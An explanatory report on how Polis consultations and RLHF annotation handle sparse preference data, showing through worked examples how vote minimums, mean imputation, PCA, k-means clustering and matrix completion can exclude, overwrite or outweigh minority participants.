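# Who gets dropped when sparse and incomplete preference data is aggregated for AI

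## Preference data and why most of it is missing

Preference data record which rules people want an AI system to follow, or which of its answers they like better. Developers and researchers collect them from members of the public, who vote on short statements about how AI should behave, and from paid workers, who compare a model's answers. Each person responds to only a small part of the material, so missing responses far outnumber the ones people gave. Software then has to produce a single result from this incomplete data, such as a list of agreed principles or a score for a model's output. Whose views reach the AI system depends partly on how the software handles the missing responses.

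### Two routes from people to a model

The best-known platform for voting on statements is Polis, open-source software from 2012. Governments in Taiwan, Finland, the United Kingdom and elsewhere have used it for public consultations. An organiser opens a conversation on a topic, typically with a couple of dozen statements. Participants see one statement at a time and press agree, disagree or pass. They can also write their own statements, in under 140 characters, for others to vote on. People do not have to vote on every statement to count, according to *Participants*, a documentation page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis.

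Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, applied this procedure to a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes how the team gathered public preferences on Polis, turned them into a "constitution", a set of principles in ordinary language, and fine-tuned a model to follow it. OpenAI reported a related exercise in 2025. It collected input from over 1,000 people worldwide and used it to revise its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company adopted some of the resulting proposals, deferred others and set some aside.

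The judgments of paid workers enter a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of an early generation of its chat models, describes the process. A worker, or annotator, writes a prompt, reads two answers from the model and picks the better one by the developer's criteria. The developer uses these choices to train a separate reward model, which can score any answer in place of the annotators, and then trains the language model to give answers that score well. As the language model changes, its answers become less like the ones the annotators judged, so Meta kept collecting new comparisons.

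*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places RLHF within a wider family of techniques, some of which skip the reward model but still need the comparisons, because they train on them directly. Developers also still use this source of data. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers.

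### The vote matrix

Votes on statements fit into a table, or vote matrix, with one row per participant and one column per statement. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) call it a "will matrix" in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. In the invented example below, five people vote on six statements about what an AI assistant should do, and a dash marks a cell with no vote.

| | 1. Admit uncertainty | 2. Refuse medical questions | 3. Report planned crimes | 4. Offer religious comfort | 5. Use humour | 6. Send children to a parent |
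|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | agree | disagree | agree | – | – | – |
| Ben | agree | – | – | – | – | – |
| Chloe | agree | disagree | – | pass | agree | – |
| Dev | disagree | agree | disagree | – | – | – |
| Eva | – | – | agree | agree | – | agree |

The five have filled 14 of the 30 cells. A matrix like this one, with most of its cells empty, is called *sparse*. RLHF comparisons fit the same format, with annotators as rows, pairs of answers as columns, and the preferred answer in each filled cell.

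The density of the matrix is the number of votes divided by the product of participants and statements, which is 47% in the example. Real consultations vary widely. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid et al., 2026) lists the size of 14 consultations from Polis and two similar platforms, Remesh and Make.org. Three of them illustrate the range.

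| Consultation | Participants | Statements | Votes | Density | Votes per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxation in Germany (Make.org) | 1,050 | 25 | 16,204 | 61.7% | 15 |
| Uber regulation in Taiwan (Polis) | 1,921 | 197 | 49,996 | 13.2% | 26 |
| Future of Europe (Make.org) | 54,421 | 4,366 | 892,273 | 0.38% | 16 |

The Europeans cast about as many votes each as the Germans, but they had 4,366 statements to vote on instead of 25, so a larger share of their possible votes is missing. The Computational Democracy Project's *Scale* page likewise says that the number of participants in Polis can grow almost without limit, but that with 10,000 comments "sparsity will be high".

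Annotation data can be just as sparse. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each from a pool of 227 annotators, a density of 1.8%. To imitate typical RLHF data, the study kept one of the four judgments at random, which lowers the density to 0.44%. With one judgment per comparison, it is impossible to tell whether people disagree, because the judgments of the other 226 annotators are missing. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) ran into this problem with a dataset in which most comparisons had a single labeller, and could use only the small remainder. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, deliberately collected some overlapping judgments. Their dataset has 233,319 comparisons, and at least ten people judged the same material for some 2,582 sets of prompts and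 answers.

### Why cells are empty

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) gives three causes for the gaps: participants come and go, new ideas keep arriving, and at some point there are more ideas than one person can consider. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) shows more clearly how much this matters in practice. It analyses the voting records of 119 Polis conversations, each with at least 100 voters.

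Most participants leave early and do not return. The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session, a quarter cast six or fewer, and at least a tenth cast no more than one. Only about 8.5% demonstrably came back for another session, though this may be an undercount because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie, so someone who returns on another device is counted as a new participant. In conversations with a short list of statements, the median participant voted on 93% of the available statements, compared with 15% in open-ended conversations, but the number of votes was similar, at 33 and 27. Gelauff estimates that 10% more statements are associated with about 2% more votes per person. This evidence is observational, and organisers differ in other ways too, but it fits the idea that people have a few minutes to give and that the density of the vote matrix depends mostly on how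 many statements the organiser lets in.

Other cells are empty because the platform never showed the participant the statement. Polis picks the next statement by a weighted lottery. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* page says the lottery favors new statements and those that help place people in the opinion landscape or seem likely to foster consensus, and gives less weight to statements that many people pass on. The Project concedes that people may pass on a statement only because an expert wrote it in technical language. Gelauff calculated from the source code that after ten votes, other things equal, a statement everybody agreed with carries 121 times the weight of one everybody disagreed with, and after thirty votes 961 times. A statement that does badly with its first voters may therefore never reach the people who would have supported it.

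Late statements also reach few participants. In the example, statement 6 arrived on the last day, when only Eva was still around. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) mentions a deadline for submitting statements as a remedy. Some Polis conversations have used one, but it also excludes the ideas of anyone who arrives later.

Other people see a statement and skip it. In Polis they usually do this by pressing pass, as Chloe did on statement 4. A pass is an entry in the matrix, but analysts do not always treat it as one. Lequeu and colleagues discard neutral votes, and the chart on the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* page uses the same yellow for a pass and for a statement the participant did not see.

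Some views go unrecorded because participants are never shown a statement or answer that expresses them. Across all the conversations combined, more than half of the statements that participants wrote never reached another voter, often because a moderator rejected them, although in the median conversation nearly nine in ten did. Annotators face a similar problem when the answers they choose between are too alike. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among answers that expressed different values, and found wide variation within every country. But when they drew four answers from a language model in the usual way, the set included an answer expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. An annotator who would prefer such an answer cannot record that preference when none is offered, however many comparisons she completes. Instructing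 one model to write four answers with diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

### When the gaps distort the result

Missing votes can bias a result if the people who did not vote would have voted differently from those who did, and statisticians classify missing data on this basis. Suppose 200 people take part in a consultation and 120 of them vote on a statement. Of the 200, 100 support the statement and 100 oppose it, so the true approval rate is 50%.

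If the platform picks the 120 voters by lot, the missing votes are *missing completely at random*, meaning the chance that a vote is missing doesn't depend on the person or their answer. About 60 supporters and 60 opponents vote, so measured approval is near 50%. Having fewer votes makes the estimate less certain, but it remains unbiased.

Data are, confusingly, called *missing at random* when the chance that a vote is missing depends only on information the dataset records. Suppose 100 of the people agreed with an earlier statement, and 80 of them support the new one. The other 100 disagreed with the earlier statement, and only 20 of them support the new one. If the software shows the new statement to 80 people from the first group and 40 from the second, it collects 64 + 8 = 72 agree votes out of 120, so approval appears to be 60%. An analyst can correct this by averaging the approval rates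 of the two groups, 80% and 20%, which gives 50% because the groups are the same size.

Now suppose everybody sees the statement, but objecting to it feels awkward. Of the 100 supporters, 80 vote; of the 100 opponents, only 40 do, and the rest skip it. Measured approval is 80 out of 120, or 67%. The skipped votes are *missing not at random*, because the chance that a vote is missing depends on what it would have been. The analyst can't detect this from the 120 votes alone, and recruiting ten times as many people would give 67% again with a smaller margin of error. To correct the estimate, the analyst needs information from outside the vote matrix, such as follow-up interviews with people who skipped, or an assumption about how those people would have voted.

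Polis's weighted lottery draws on recorded votes, so the gaps it creates are, at least in principle, of the missing-at-random type. Between March 2025 and July 2026 a software bug gave every statement the same weight, so the gaps from that period are closer to missing completely at random. In practice, gaps in Polis data are harder to correct for than those in the example, because the exported data do not record which statements each participant saw.

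Passing and leaving are more worrying, but the evidence on them is only suggestive. Gelauff found that people take about 10% longer to vote when they disagree with the majority. This held in 153 of 155 conversations, so dissent seems to take slightly more effort. The pass rate was also 6.7 percentage points higher for statements that moderators later rejected than for other statements in the same conversation with as many votes, but disagreement was not significantly higher. People who disliked the rejected statements may have preferred to pass, or the statements may just have been unclear. We cannot tell from vote records alone how many opponents stayed silent.

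### Excluded, overwritten, outweighed

A person can take part and still drop out of the result. The people in the example matrix show how.

Ben cast one vote. If the software requires at least two, it deletes his row, and he is *excluded*. Exclusion can also remove single answers and leave the person in. When a moderator rejects a statement after people have voted on it, Polis blanks out those votes before it groups like-minded participants. In Gelauff's data, participants had cast roughly 161,000 votes on other people's statements that moderators later rejected.

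Chloe voted on four statements but not on the third. If a method needs a complete matrix, the software has to fill the gap with an estimate, a step called imputation. It might copy Ana's "agree" into the empty cell because Chloe voted like Ana on statements 1 and 2. Chloe is then *overwritten*. She may well have agreed, but if she objects to AI systems that report on their users, the matrix now lists her as a supporter. Grossi considers imputation democratically problematic because it attributes attitudes to participants who never expressed them. Lequeu and colleagues found that such predictions, also called *preference inference*, can shift a whole group's apparent approval even when they get most individual votes right.

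The software keeps Dev's row unchanged, but he is *outweighed*. He loses on all three statements he voted on, by 3 to 1, 2 to 1 and 2 to 1, so if the result is a list of majority positions, deleting him would not change it. In a consultation with thousands of participants, deleting almost any one person would leave the result unchanged, even someone on the winning side, so the useful test is to delete everyone who votes like Dev and see whether the result changes. Somebody has to lose a vote, so being outweighed is not unfair in itself. It becomes a problem when the same people lose on everything and the organiser presents the outcome as the view of all participants.

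The people most at risk are therefore those who cast few votes, those who haven't rated an item the method needs, and those whose answers are unusual. These risks can also combine. If the software keeps Ben and fills in his row, the row will contain one real vote and five guesses. Dev may still be excluded if a quality check wrongly flags his answers as careless.

Such checks exist because some rows don't reflect anyone's considered opinion. People click through without reading, and bots vote. Gelauff dropped two conversations over doubts about the integrity of the votes. But low effort, automation and sincere dissent can produce the same pattern in a matrix. At least a tenth of the participants in Gelauff's data agreed with every statement they voted on, as would a simple bot or a visitor who read one statement, liked it and left. Dev's votes might likewise reflect minority views or a mix-up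 of the buttons.

Annotators pose much the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats both mistakes and disagreement as label noise, while acknowledging that some tasks have no one correct preference. Checking whether people contradict themselves does not cleanly separate mistakes from disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that in PRISM, a widely used dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had scored. A filter that removed everyone who was inconsistent would therefore remove the typical annotator. Aggregators still filter, because otherwise random clicking would count as much as a considered answer, but any rule strict enough to catch most of the random clicking will probably also exclude some people like Ben and Dev.

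## Vote minimums and opinion groups in Polis

Anthropic used Polis for its public constitution. Polis leaves people who vote on too few statements out of its opinion groups, the clusters of similar voters around which it organises its results. For everyone else, the software fills in missing votes with averages, places each person on a two-dimensional map and divides the map into two to five groups. The views of people who meet the minimum can still be lost in these steps, because the map may leave out the subject on which they differ from everyone else, or their group may be too small to stay separate.

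### The seven-vote minimum

Polis assigns people to an opinion group only if they have cast at least seven votes, or voted on every statement if there are fewer than seven. A pass counts as a vote. *Polis*, the developers' account of their methods (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), calls the figure "somewhat arbitrary" and says they tuned it from experience. *Minimum Voting Threshold*, from the Computational Democracy Project, calls it a "magic number" and adds that the minimum is sometimes stricter.

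Nobody in the five-person example above would qualify, since even Chloe voted on only four of the six statements. But when fewer than 15 people qualify, the software adds the most active of the others until it has 15.

The vote minimum can surprise organisers. On the software's GitHub forum, CIVITAS-John asked, *Why is there 109 people voted but only 49 grouped?* The only reply was that people have to vote at least seven times. In that Polis conversation, the minimum had excluded 60 of the 109 voters (55%) from the opinion groups.

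That share is probably unusual. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six votes or fewer in their first session and few returned, so the minimum excludes roughly a quarter of the 113,257 participants, or about 28,000 people. One very large conversation, the German left-wing movement Aufstehen's, strongly influences this figure because it supplied nearly 30% of the participants.

When someone visits can also affect whether they are included. The engine recalculates as votes arrive, compares each person's votes with the current number of statements, and never removes anyone it has admitted. Suppose a conversation opens with five statements, and an early visitor answers all five and leaves. The minimum is then five, so she is included permanently. Two weeks later there are 60 statements and the minimum is seven, so a visitor who answers only the same five is excluded. If the engine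 checked only once, at the end, it would exclude both.

In *IGNORE -- crash from spr#2495*, an accidental duplicate of a proposed code change, the Polis developer jucor (2026) found that the running check admits only one or two extra participants per conversation. The effect is probably so small because organisers rarely open with so few statements; the median in Gelauff's data is 23.

The same code change also fixed a larger fault. The developers are moving the engine from Clojure, its original programming language, to Python, and the Python version raised the minimum as the number of statements grew. In a conversation on biodiversity with 314 statements, the minimum was 8.8 votes, so participants needed nine. The Python version also ignored votes on statements that moderators had rejected, so a person who had cast eight votes could be left with five and lose eligibility. Correcting both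 faults raised the number of participants eligible for a group from 428 to 441 out of 536, which still leaves out 95 people, or 18%.

Votes from people below the minimum still count in some calculations. The original engine uses everyone's votes to calculate the axes of the map and applies the minimum only when it forms the groups. Red Dwarf's *API Reference*, the manual for a separate Python reconstruction of the Polis calculations, specifies that the list of overall majority positions also draws on all votes. But these people are missing from every figure that Polis gives for a group, and Polis uses those figures to look for agreement across groups.

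### Filling the gaps

The next calculation needs a complete matrix, so Polis fills each empty cell with the average of the votes that other people cast on that statement, counting agree as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. In the example matrix, Chloe did not vote on whether an AI system should report planned crimes. Ana and Eva agreed and Dev disagreed, so the software gives Chloe their average, +0.33. Statisticians call this mean imputation. Grossi says it may be crude and suggests avoiding it with better ways of choosing which statements to show people, or with better estimates.

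Polis overwrites Chloe, in the report's terms, only when it places her on the map. To estimate how many people in a group agree with a statement, it counts recorded votes.

Polis assumes that people agree with the statements they write, and records an agree vote for them without asking. Gelauff tested this assumption by using each author's earlier votes to predict their opinion of their own statement. He could do this for 6,980 statements, and predicted that the author disagreed with 18.5% of them. Such predictions are often wrong, so the true share may be lower. But predicted support for people's own statements was only slightly higher than for the next statement they voted on, which is weak evidence for a vote that Polis records as certain. Some people presumably submit a view they reject to see how others respond.

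Before drawing the map, the software subtracts each statement's average from every vote on it, a step called centring. Suppose 80% of voters agreed with a statement and 20% disagreed, giving an average of +0.6. After centring, an agree vote becomes +0.4 and a disagree vote −1.6. A missing vote becomes zero, because the software had filled it with the average. A pass becomes −0.6, which is on the same side of zero as a disagree vote. According to Gelauff, 82% of Polis statements with at least ten votes attract more agreement than disagreement, so passing usually moves people toward those who disagree, while leaving without voting does not move them.

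### From votes to a map

With 100 statements, each person's votes define a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in this space along which people differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most after that, and so on. Polis uses the first two directions as the axes of its map. Each statement has a weight on each axis, and a person's coordinate on an axis is the sum of their centred votes, each multiplied by that statement's weight.

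People who vote on few statements end up near the centre of the map, whatever they think. Suppose each vote moves a participant one unit in the same direction, so voting on all 100 statements would put her 100 units from the centre. If she votes on only ten, picked at random, the other 90 count as zero and she lands at 10 units, or 10% of her true distance. Real votes move people by different amounts, so 10% is only an average, and any one person may land nearer or farther.

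Small and colleagues describe a correction for this. Polis multiplies each person's coordinates by √(C/Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number the person voted on. For Farah the factor is √(100/10), or about 3.2, which raises her expected distance from 10% to 32%.

| Votes on 100 statements | Expected distance before correction | Factor | Expected distance after correction |
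|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10.0 | 10% |
| 7 | 7% | 3.8 | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.2 | 32% |
| 50 | 50% | 1.4 | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 1.0 | 100% |

Multiplying by the full ratio, 10 in Farah's case, would restore her expected distance. The developers tried this and found it "overly aggressive" early in a conversation, because it treats a person's first few votes as a reliable guide to all the others. The square root is a compromise. In open-ended conversations, where the median participant votes on 15% of the available statements, it brings that participant's expected distance to only about 39% of its full value. The outer parts of the map therefore contain mostly people who voted a lot.

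The correction has two known problems, which work in opposite directions. Polis tends to first show people the statements that best separate the groups, so ten early votes reveal more than ten random ones, and the factor may push people too far out. The second problem is a bug that Small and colleagues reported in 2021 and promised to fix. The software counted rejected statements as if everyone had voted on them. Suppose moderators reject 60 of 100 statements and a participant votes on 10 of the remaining 40. The factor should be √(40/10), or 2, which would put her at 50% of her true distance. With the bug, the software counts 70 votes out of 100, so the factor is only 1.2 and she lands at 30%. Heavy moderation is common; across the conversations Gelauff studied, moderators rejected nearly half of the statements that participants wrote.

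### How a small minority is absorbed

A minority can disappear even if its members vote on everything. Suppose 1,000 people vote on 25 statements about an AI assistant. Ten statements concern privacy and split people 500 to 500. Five concern humour and split them 700 to 300. The last ten concern religious advice, on which 50 believers oppose the other 950. Everyone votes consistently within each subject, but their views on one subject are unrelated to their views on the others.

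PCA ranks its axes by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a share p of people agree with a statement and the rest disagree, its variance is 4p(1 − p). That gives 1 for an even split, 0.84 for 70 to 30, and 0.19 for 95 to 5. Multiplying by the number of statements on a subject gives that subject's total variance.

| Subject | Statements | Split | Variance per statement | Total |
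|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 10 | 500–500 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Humour | 5 | 700–300 | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| Religious advice | 10 | 950–50 | 0.19 | 1.9 |

Polis keeps two axes, so the map shows privacy and humour and omits religious advice. The 50 believers' positions on the map depend only on the other two subjects, so they are scattered across the same groups as everyone else. In each group about 95% of people support the majority view on religious advice, so that view looks like common ground. The believers would need 23 statements on religion, instead of ten, to displace humour from the map.

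Missing votes make this harder. If only 100 of the 1,000 people see a statement, the other 900 cells are filled with its average vote, which reduces its variance to a tenth of the variance among those 100. A minority that raises its subject late therefore has very little influence on the axes. The submission deadline mentioned earlier would help. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* gives the example of a two-week conversation that stops accepting statements after the first week.

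Many participants' statements never reach another voter, even when the list of statements is short. In Gelauff's data, this happened to 60% of submissions in conversations where people typically got through most of the list, and to 54% in open-ended ones. The unseen statements were concentrated in a few conversations with very many submissions.

Organisers' statements probably have more than their share of influence on the map. In the median conversation, the statements they write before it opens make up 18% of the final set. But 29% of votes on these statements are disagreements, compared with 17% for participants' statements, and statements that divide people more evenly have more variance. Organisers' statements are also available from the start, so more people can vote on them.

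A minority that is visible on the map can still end up without a group of its own when Polis forms the groups. Polis uses k-means, a standard method that starts with k centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until little changes. (To save computing time, Polis first sorts people into up to 100 small clusters, then groups those.) The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between people and the centre of their group.

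This total depends on the number of people in each group, so merging a small group into another adds less to it than merging two large groups the same distance apart. Merging groups of sizes a and b, whose centres are a distance d apart, raises the total by ab/(a + b) × d². If d is 1, merging two groups of 300 people adds 150, but merging a group of 20 into one of 300 adds only about 19. If k is too low to keep every cluster separate, k-means will tend to merge the group of 20 into another. Grossi makes the related objection that some people may end up in a group whose centre is far from their own position.

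Polis chooses the number of groups, k, by trying each value from two to five and picking the one with the highest average silhouette score. Each point on the map has a silhouette of (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, where a is its average distance to points in its own group and b is its average distance to points in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 when groups are compact and far apart. A small group has little effect on the average, so it can be merged into a larger one even when the chosen k is well below five. The software never considers a single group, so it divides even people who agree about nearly everything.

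Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, criticise relying on any single division of the participants, because it may miss important disagreements. They propose using each statement in turn to divide participants into those who approve of it and those who do not. To find out whether a statement appeals across divides, they measure its support on both sides of every division and average the results.

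In the example, ten of the 25 divisions separate the believers from everyone else. If 950 people but none of the believers support a statement on religious advice, and Polis forms two groups from the privacy and humour votes, the statement gets about 95% support in each group. Polis multiplies these rates in its group-aware consensus score, which gives 0.90. With the 25 divisions, the product is still about 0.90 for the 15 statements on privacy and humour, but it is zero for the ten on religion because none of the believers support the statement, so the average falls to 0.54. The believers' objection therefore lowers the score, even though the proposal does not give them a group of their own. In tests on French presidential election data and on Polis votes, Blair and colleagues also found that their measures were considerably less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method.

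### Groups that outsiders cannot reproduce

*It Takes Three to Converse* gives reasons to be careful with the number of groups Polis finds in a conversation, which journalists and organisers often report first. Gelauff found usable public data for 271 conversations and selected 119, leaving out small ones and those with no clear start and end. The 119 conversations contain about 6.5 million votes. The median conversation had 332 participants and 128 statements, lasted 11 days and collected about 32 votes per person.

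For 112 of these conversations he recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, keeping the engine's settings but starting afresh.

| Groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recalculated (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 (75%) | 70 (63%) |
| 3 | 20 (18%) | 15 (13%) |
| 4 | 6 (5%) | 15 (13%) |
| 5 | 3 (3%) | 12 (11%) |

The recalculation found the same number of groups as Polis in 70 conversations, more in 33 and fewer in nine. Gelauff does not argue that his numbers are more correct or give the sizes of the additional groups, so some may be small minorities that Polis had merged with their neighbours, and others may be accidents of the method. But in nearly 30% of the conversations, the same votes and settings could have produced a report with more groups than the one people read.

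The difference comes from how the engine updates. A conversation runs for days, and the engine recalculates as votes come in. It starts each round from the axes and group centres of the previous round, which is faster and keeps the map stable while people look at it. But k-means can settle on different groupings from different starting points, so groups that formed early can persist after the votes have changed. According to Small and colleagues, the engine also changes the number of groups only after a new number has come out best at least four times in a row. If voting stops after the third time, the old number remains in the report.

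Outsiders cannot retrace these steps. Polis exports the votes and each person's final group, but not the intermediate positions or the times when the engine recalculated. The exports also don't show when a moderator rejected a statement, which matters because the engine ignores votes on that statement from then on. Gelauff tried to reproduce the reported groups from the exports but failed, and found several bugs in the code. Random starting points do not explain the failure, because the results were identical in 97.8% of cases when he ran the calculation from six of them.

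A participant who believes Polis put her in the wrong group can therefore see the assignment but cannot check how the engine produced it. The same is true of a minority that suspects it should have had its own group.

### The case for a minimum

The main argument for a minimum is that a few votes give little evidence of where a person stands. A participant who clicks at random, moving one unit in either direction with each vote, will typically be about √n units from the centre after n votes, because random steps partly cancel out. The correction multiplies this distance by √(100/n), which puts him at about 10 units however often he votes. Farah's votes all point the same way, so the correction puts her at 10 units after one vote, 26 after seven and 32 after ten. Her distance from the centre is therefore the same as the random clicker's after one vote, but more than two and a half times his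 after seven.

People with very few votes also end up at the same points. Those who vote only once, on the same statement, land on one of three points, depending on whether they agree, disagree or pass. At least a tenth of participants cast no more than one vote in their first session. If the engine kept them all, k-means could group people with very few votes together as an opinion group. Small and colleagues give this "clumping up" near the centre as their reason for the minimum.

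None of this is a reason to set the minimum at exactly seven. With six votes, Farah would be at 24 units, barely closer than with seven, but the engine would leave her out of the groups instead of counting her as a full member. Because the minimum counts votes and not the thought behind them, the engine also includes someone who passes on seven statements but excludes someone who gives six careful answers.

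The minimum offers even less protection against careless voters. The median first session has 28 votes in about four minutes, so at that pace seven votes take one minute. Somebody who clicks without reading would need less time, and a bot can cast any number of votes. The rule instead removes people who leave early, who may be bored, busy or struggling with the language of the statements. Gelauff does not compare the opinions of people below and above the minimum, so we do not know how much their absence changes the groups. If people who find the statements badly framed leave sooner, their votes would be missing not at random, and the groups would overrepresent people who were comfortable with the framing.

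### Other ways to form the groups

Organisers who want to include more people can lower the vote minimum after the conversation has closed. In the Computational Democracy Project's analysis notebooks, the minimum is a constant that an analyst can set as low as one, and Red Dwarf also lets the user choose it. Lowering it brings back people with few votes, along with the unstable positions and piles that the rule was meant to prevent. A cautious analyst could form the groups from people with many votes, then assign everyone else to the nearest group and mark those assignments as uncertain.

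Gelauff recommends that every organiser run a fresh analysis of this sort once all the votes are in. Red Dwarf makes this fairly easy, because it can load a conversation from its web address and run the Polis calculations on the raw votes. It repeats the method but cannot recover the steps the original engine took to reach its groups. Analysts also need to handle the files with some care, because the export includes votes that the engine left out of the clustering, such as those on rejected statements. The export also codes "agree" as +1, whereas the Polis database codes it as −1.

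A new analysis can cover only some of the statements. *Subconversation*, by the Computational Democracy Project, describes a consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, with hundreds of statements, including about 20 on opioids and another 20 on homelessness. An analyst can form groups from the votes on one of these subjects alone. In the worked example, if the analysis covered only the ten statements on religious advice, that subject would become the main axis of the map, and the minority of 50 believers would form a clear group. But the analyst has to suspect that the disagreement exists, and fewer people will have cast seven votes on a single subject.

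The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges in *Opinion Groups* that there is no single right way to find groups and that k-means can detect only a limited range of patterns. It values k-means for its predictable, easily interpreted results and says it is unlikely to change the live engine without weighing the trade-offs. For experiments, Red Dwarf lets users set the number of groups themselves, replace PCA with PaCMAP or LocalMAP, which try to keep similar people close together, or replace k-means with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of the map and does not need the number of groups in advance.

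These options can also lose people. HDBSCAN can leave people outside the dense regions without a group. PaCMAP and LocalMAP still start from a matrix in which averages replace the missing votes, and Red Dwarf applies the correction for people with few votes only when the user chooses PCA. These choices already matter outside research. According to Gelauff, Agora and Voxit, two platforms modelled on Polis, now use Red Dwarf to compute their groups, and Finland uses Voxit nationally. Another option is to estimate the missing votes more accurately, and the next section covers methods that learn to predict them.

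Some evidence suggests that participants would welcome a different method. Gelauff cites a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, from Naveen Venkat's 2024 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People who saw a summary produced by a method from social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, felt better represented than those who saw one from Polis. Helping people feel represented is one purpose of a consultation, though it does not ensure that they are counted.

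Grossi takes the criticism further and asks for methods with fairness built into their objective. PCA minimises the total squared distance between people's full set of votes and their positions on the map, and that total can be low even when a few people's loss is large. In the worked example, the average vote on each religious statement is 0.9. When the map omits that axis, each of the 950 people in the majority loses 0.1² on each of ten statements, or 0.1 altogether, while each of the 50 believers loses 1.9² on each, or 36.1 altogether. A fair version might minimise the loss of the worst-off group instead of the total. If the map omitted humour, the 300 people on the smaller side of that axis would lose only 9.8 each, so a map designed in this way would show privacy and religious advice.

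A method that protects minority groups needs those groups to be defined first, but in Polis the analysis is supposed to discover them. Organisers could define groups in advance using answers to background questions, which Polis calls meta-statements, but this would help only the minorities they thought to ask about.

Fair clustering has a similar limit. Grossi points to several alternatives to k-means, including clustering with proportional fairness, which does not require groups to be defined in advance. With n people and k centres, it requires that no set of at least n/k people could all be closer to some other centre than to any of the chosen ones. With 1,000 people and five groups, the guarantee applies to sets of 200 or more, so it would not protect the 50 believers. Grossi lists both fair dimension reduction and fair clustering of incomplete votes as open problems.

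## Predicting the votes people did not cast

Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, regardless of how the participant voted on other statements. Preference inference instead predicts a person's missing votes from the votes they did cast and the votes of similar people. The consultation platform Remesh fills gaps this way, and Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, uses the same mathematics to decide which notes to publish. Predictions that are more accurate on average can still be inaccurate for some people. Those who cast few votes get predictions close to the average, and a view that few people hold may have no influence on the predictions.

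### Vectors for people and statements

The standard method is matrix completion by factorisation. The software describes each person and each statement with a short list of numbers, or vector. If the list has only one number, a person's number might express how much she values privacy, and a statement's number how strongly it favours privacy. Nobody sets these meanings in advance. The software looks for whatever numbers best reproduce the recorded votes, and predicts a missing vote like this:

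predicted vote = m + u · t

Here m is the average vote on the statement, u is the person's vector and t is the statement's vector. The dot means that the software multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. To find the vectors, it minimises

Σ (v − m − u · t)² + λ (Σ |u|² + Σ |t|²)

The first sum covers only the recorded votes, v, and measures how far the predictions miss them. The rest, known as regularisation, penalises large numbers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the software could use extreme numbers to fit a person's only two votes perfectly, then make wild predictions about all their other votes.

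Suppose Gita and Hugo hold identical views on privacy. Gita has voted on two privacy statements and Hugo on 16, and both agreed with every statement they voted on. Each statement has an average vote of 0 and a vector of +1, and λ is 4. For a person with n such votes, the software chooses the u that minimises n(1 − u)² + 4u², which is n/(n + 4). Gita's u is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and Hugo's is 16/20, or 0.80.

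Now the software predicts their votes on a less popular privacy statement, that an AI assistant should never pass conversations to the police. The statement's vector is also +1, but its average is −0.5 because three quarters of voters disagreed. The prediction for Hugo is −0.5 + 0.80 = +0.30, which counts as agreement. The prediction for Gita is −0.5 + 0.33 = −0.17, which counts as disagreement. The software has assigned her the majority view, although both of her votes suggested she would agree. She would have needed to cast five votes for the software to predict agreement.

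This caution is sensible for most people, since two votes are weak evidence of anyone's views. But it disadvantages people who cast few votes and differ from the majority.

### Views without a dimension

Matrix completion can also lose a minority whose members vote a lot. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, Polis lost the 50 believers' disagreement over religious advice because its map has only two axes. Matrix completion can lose it even with no limit on the length of the vectors, because each extra dimension adds to the penalty and the software keeps a dimension only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

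When everyone votes on every statement, a dimension is kept if and only if its strength, or singular value, exceeds λ. That strength is the square root of the product of the number of people and the total variance the dimension explains. If people vote on a random quarter of the statements, the errors add up to only about a quarter as much while the penalty stays the same, so the threshold is roughly four times as high. With λ at 12, it rises from 12 to about 48.

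| Subject | Total variance | Strength | All votes recorded (threshold 12) | A quarter recorded (threshold 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 10.0 | 100 | kept | kept |
| Humour | 4.2 | 65 | kept | kept |
| Religious advice | 1.9 | 44 | kept | lost |

Without the religious dimension, the software predicts every missing vote on religious advice from the average, which is +0.9 in favour of the majority position. This gives the wrong prediction for all 50 believers, although it is right for the other 95% of participants.

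A smaller λ would keep the dimension, but it would also keep patterns that arose by chance. Developers usually choose λ by hiding some votes and testing which value predicts them best. Since the believers cast only 5% of the votes, errors in predicting their votes have little effect on that choice.

### Other ways to predict a vote

Collaborative filtering doesn't use vectors. One version finds people whose votes correlate with Gita's and copies their votes. Another finds statements with a pattern of votes similar to the one she didn't vote on, and copies her own votes on those. Because Gita cast only two votes, she matches a great many people perfectly, including some who would disagree with her about everything else.

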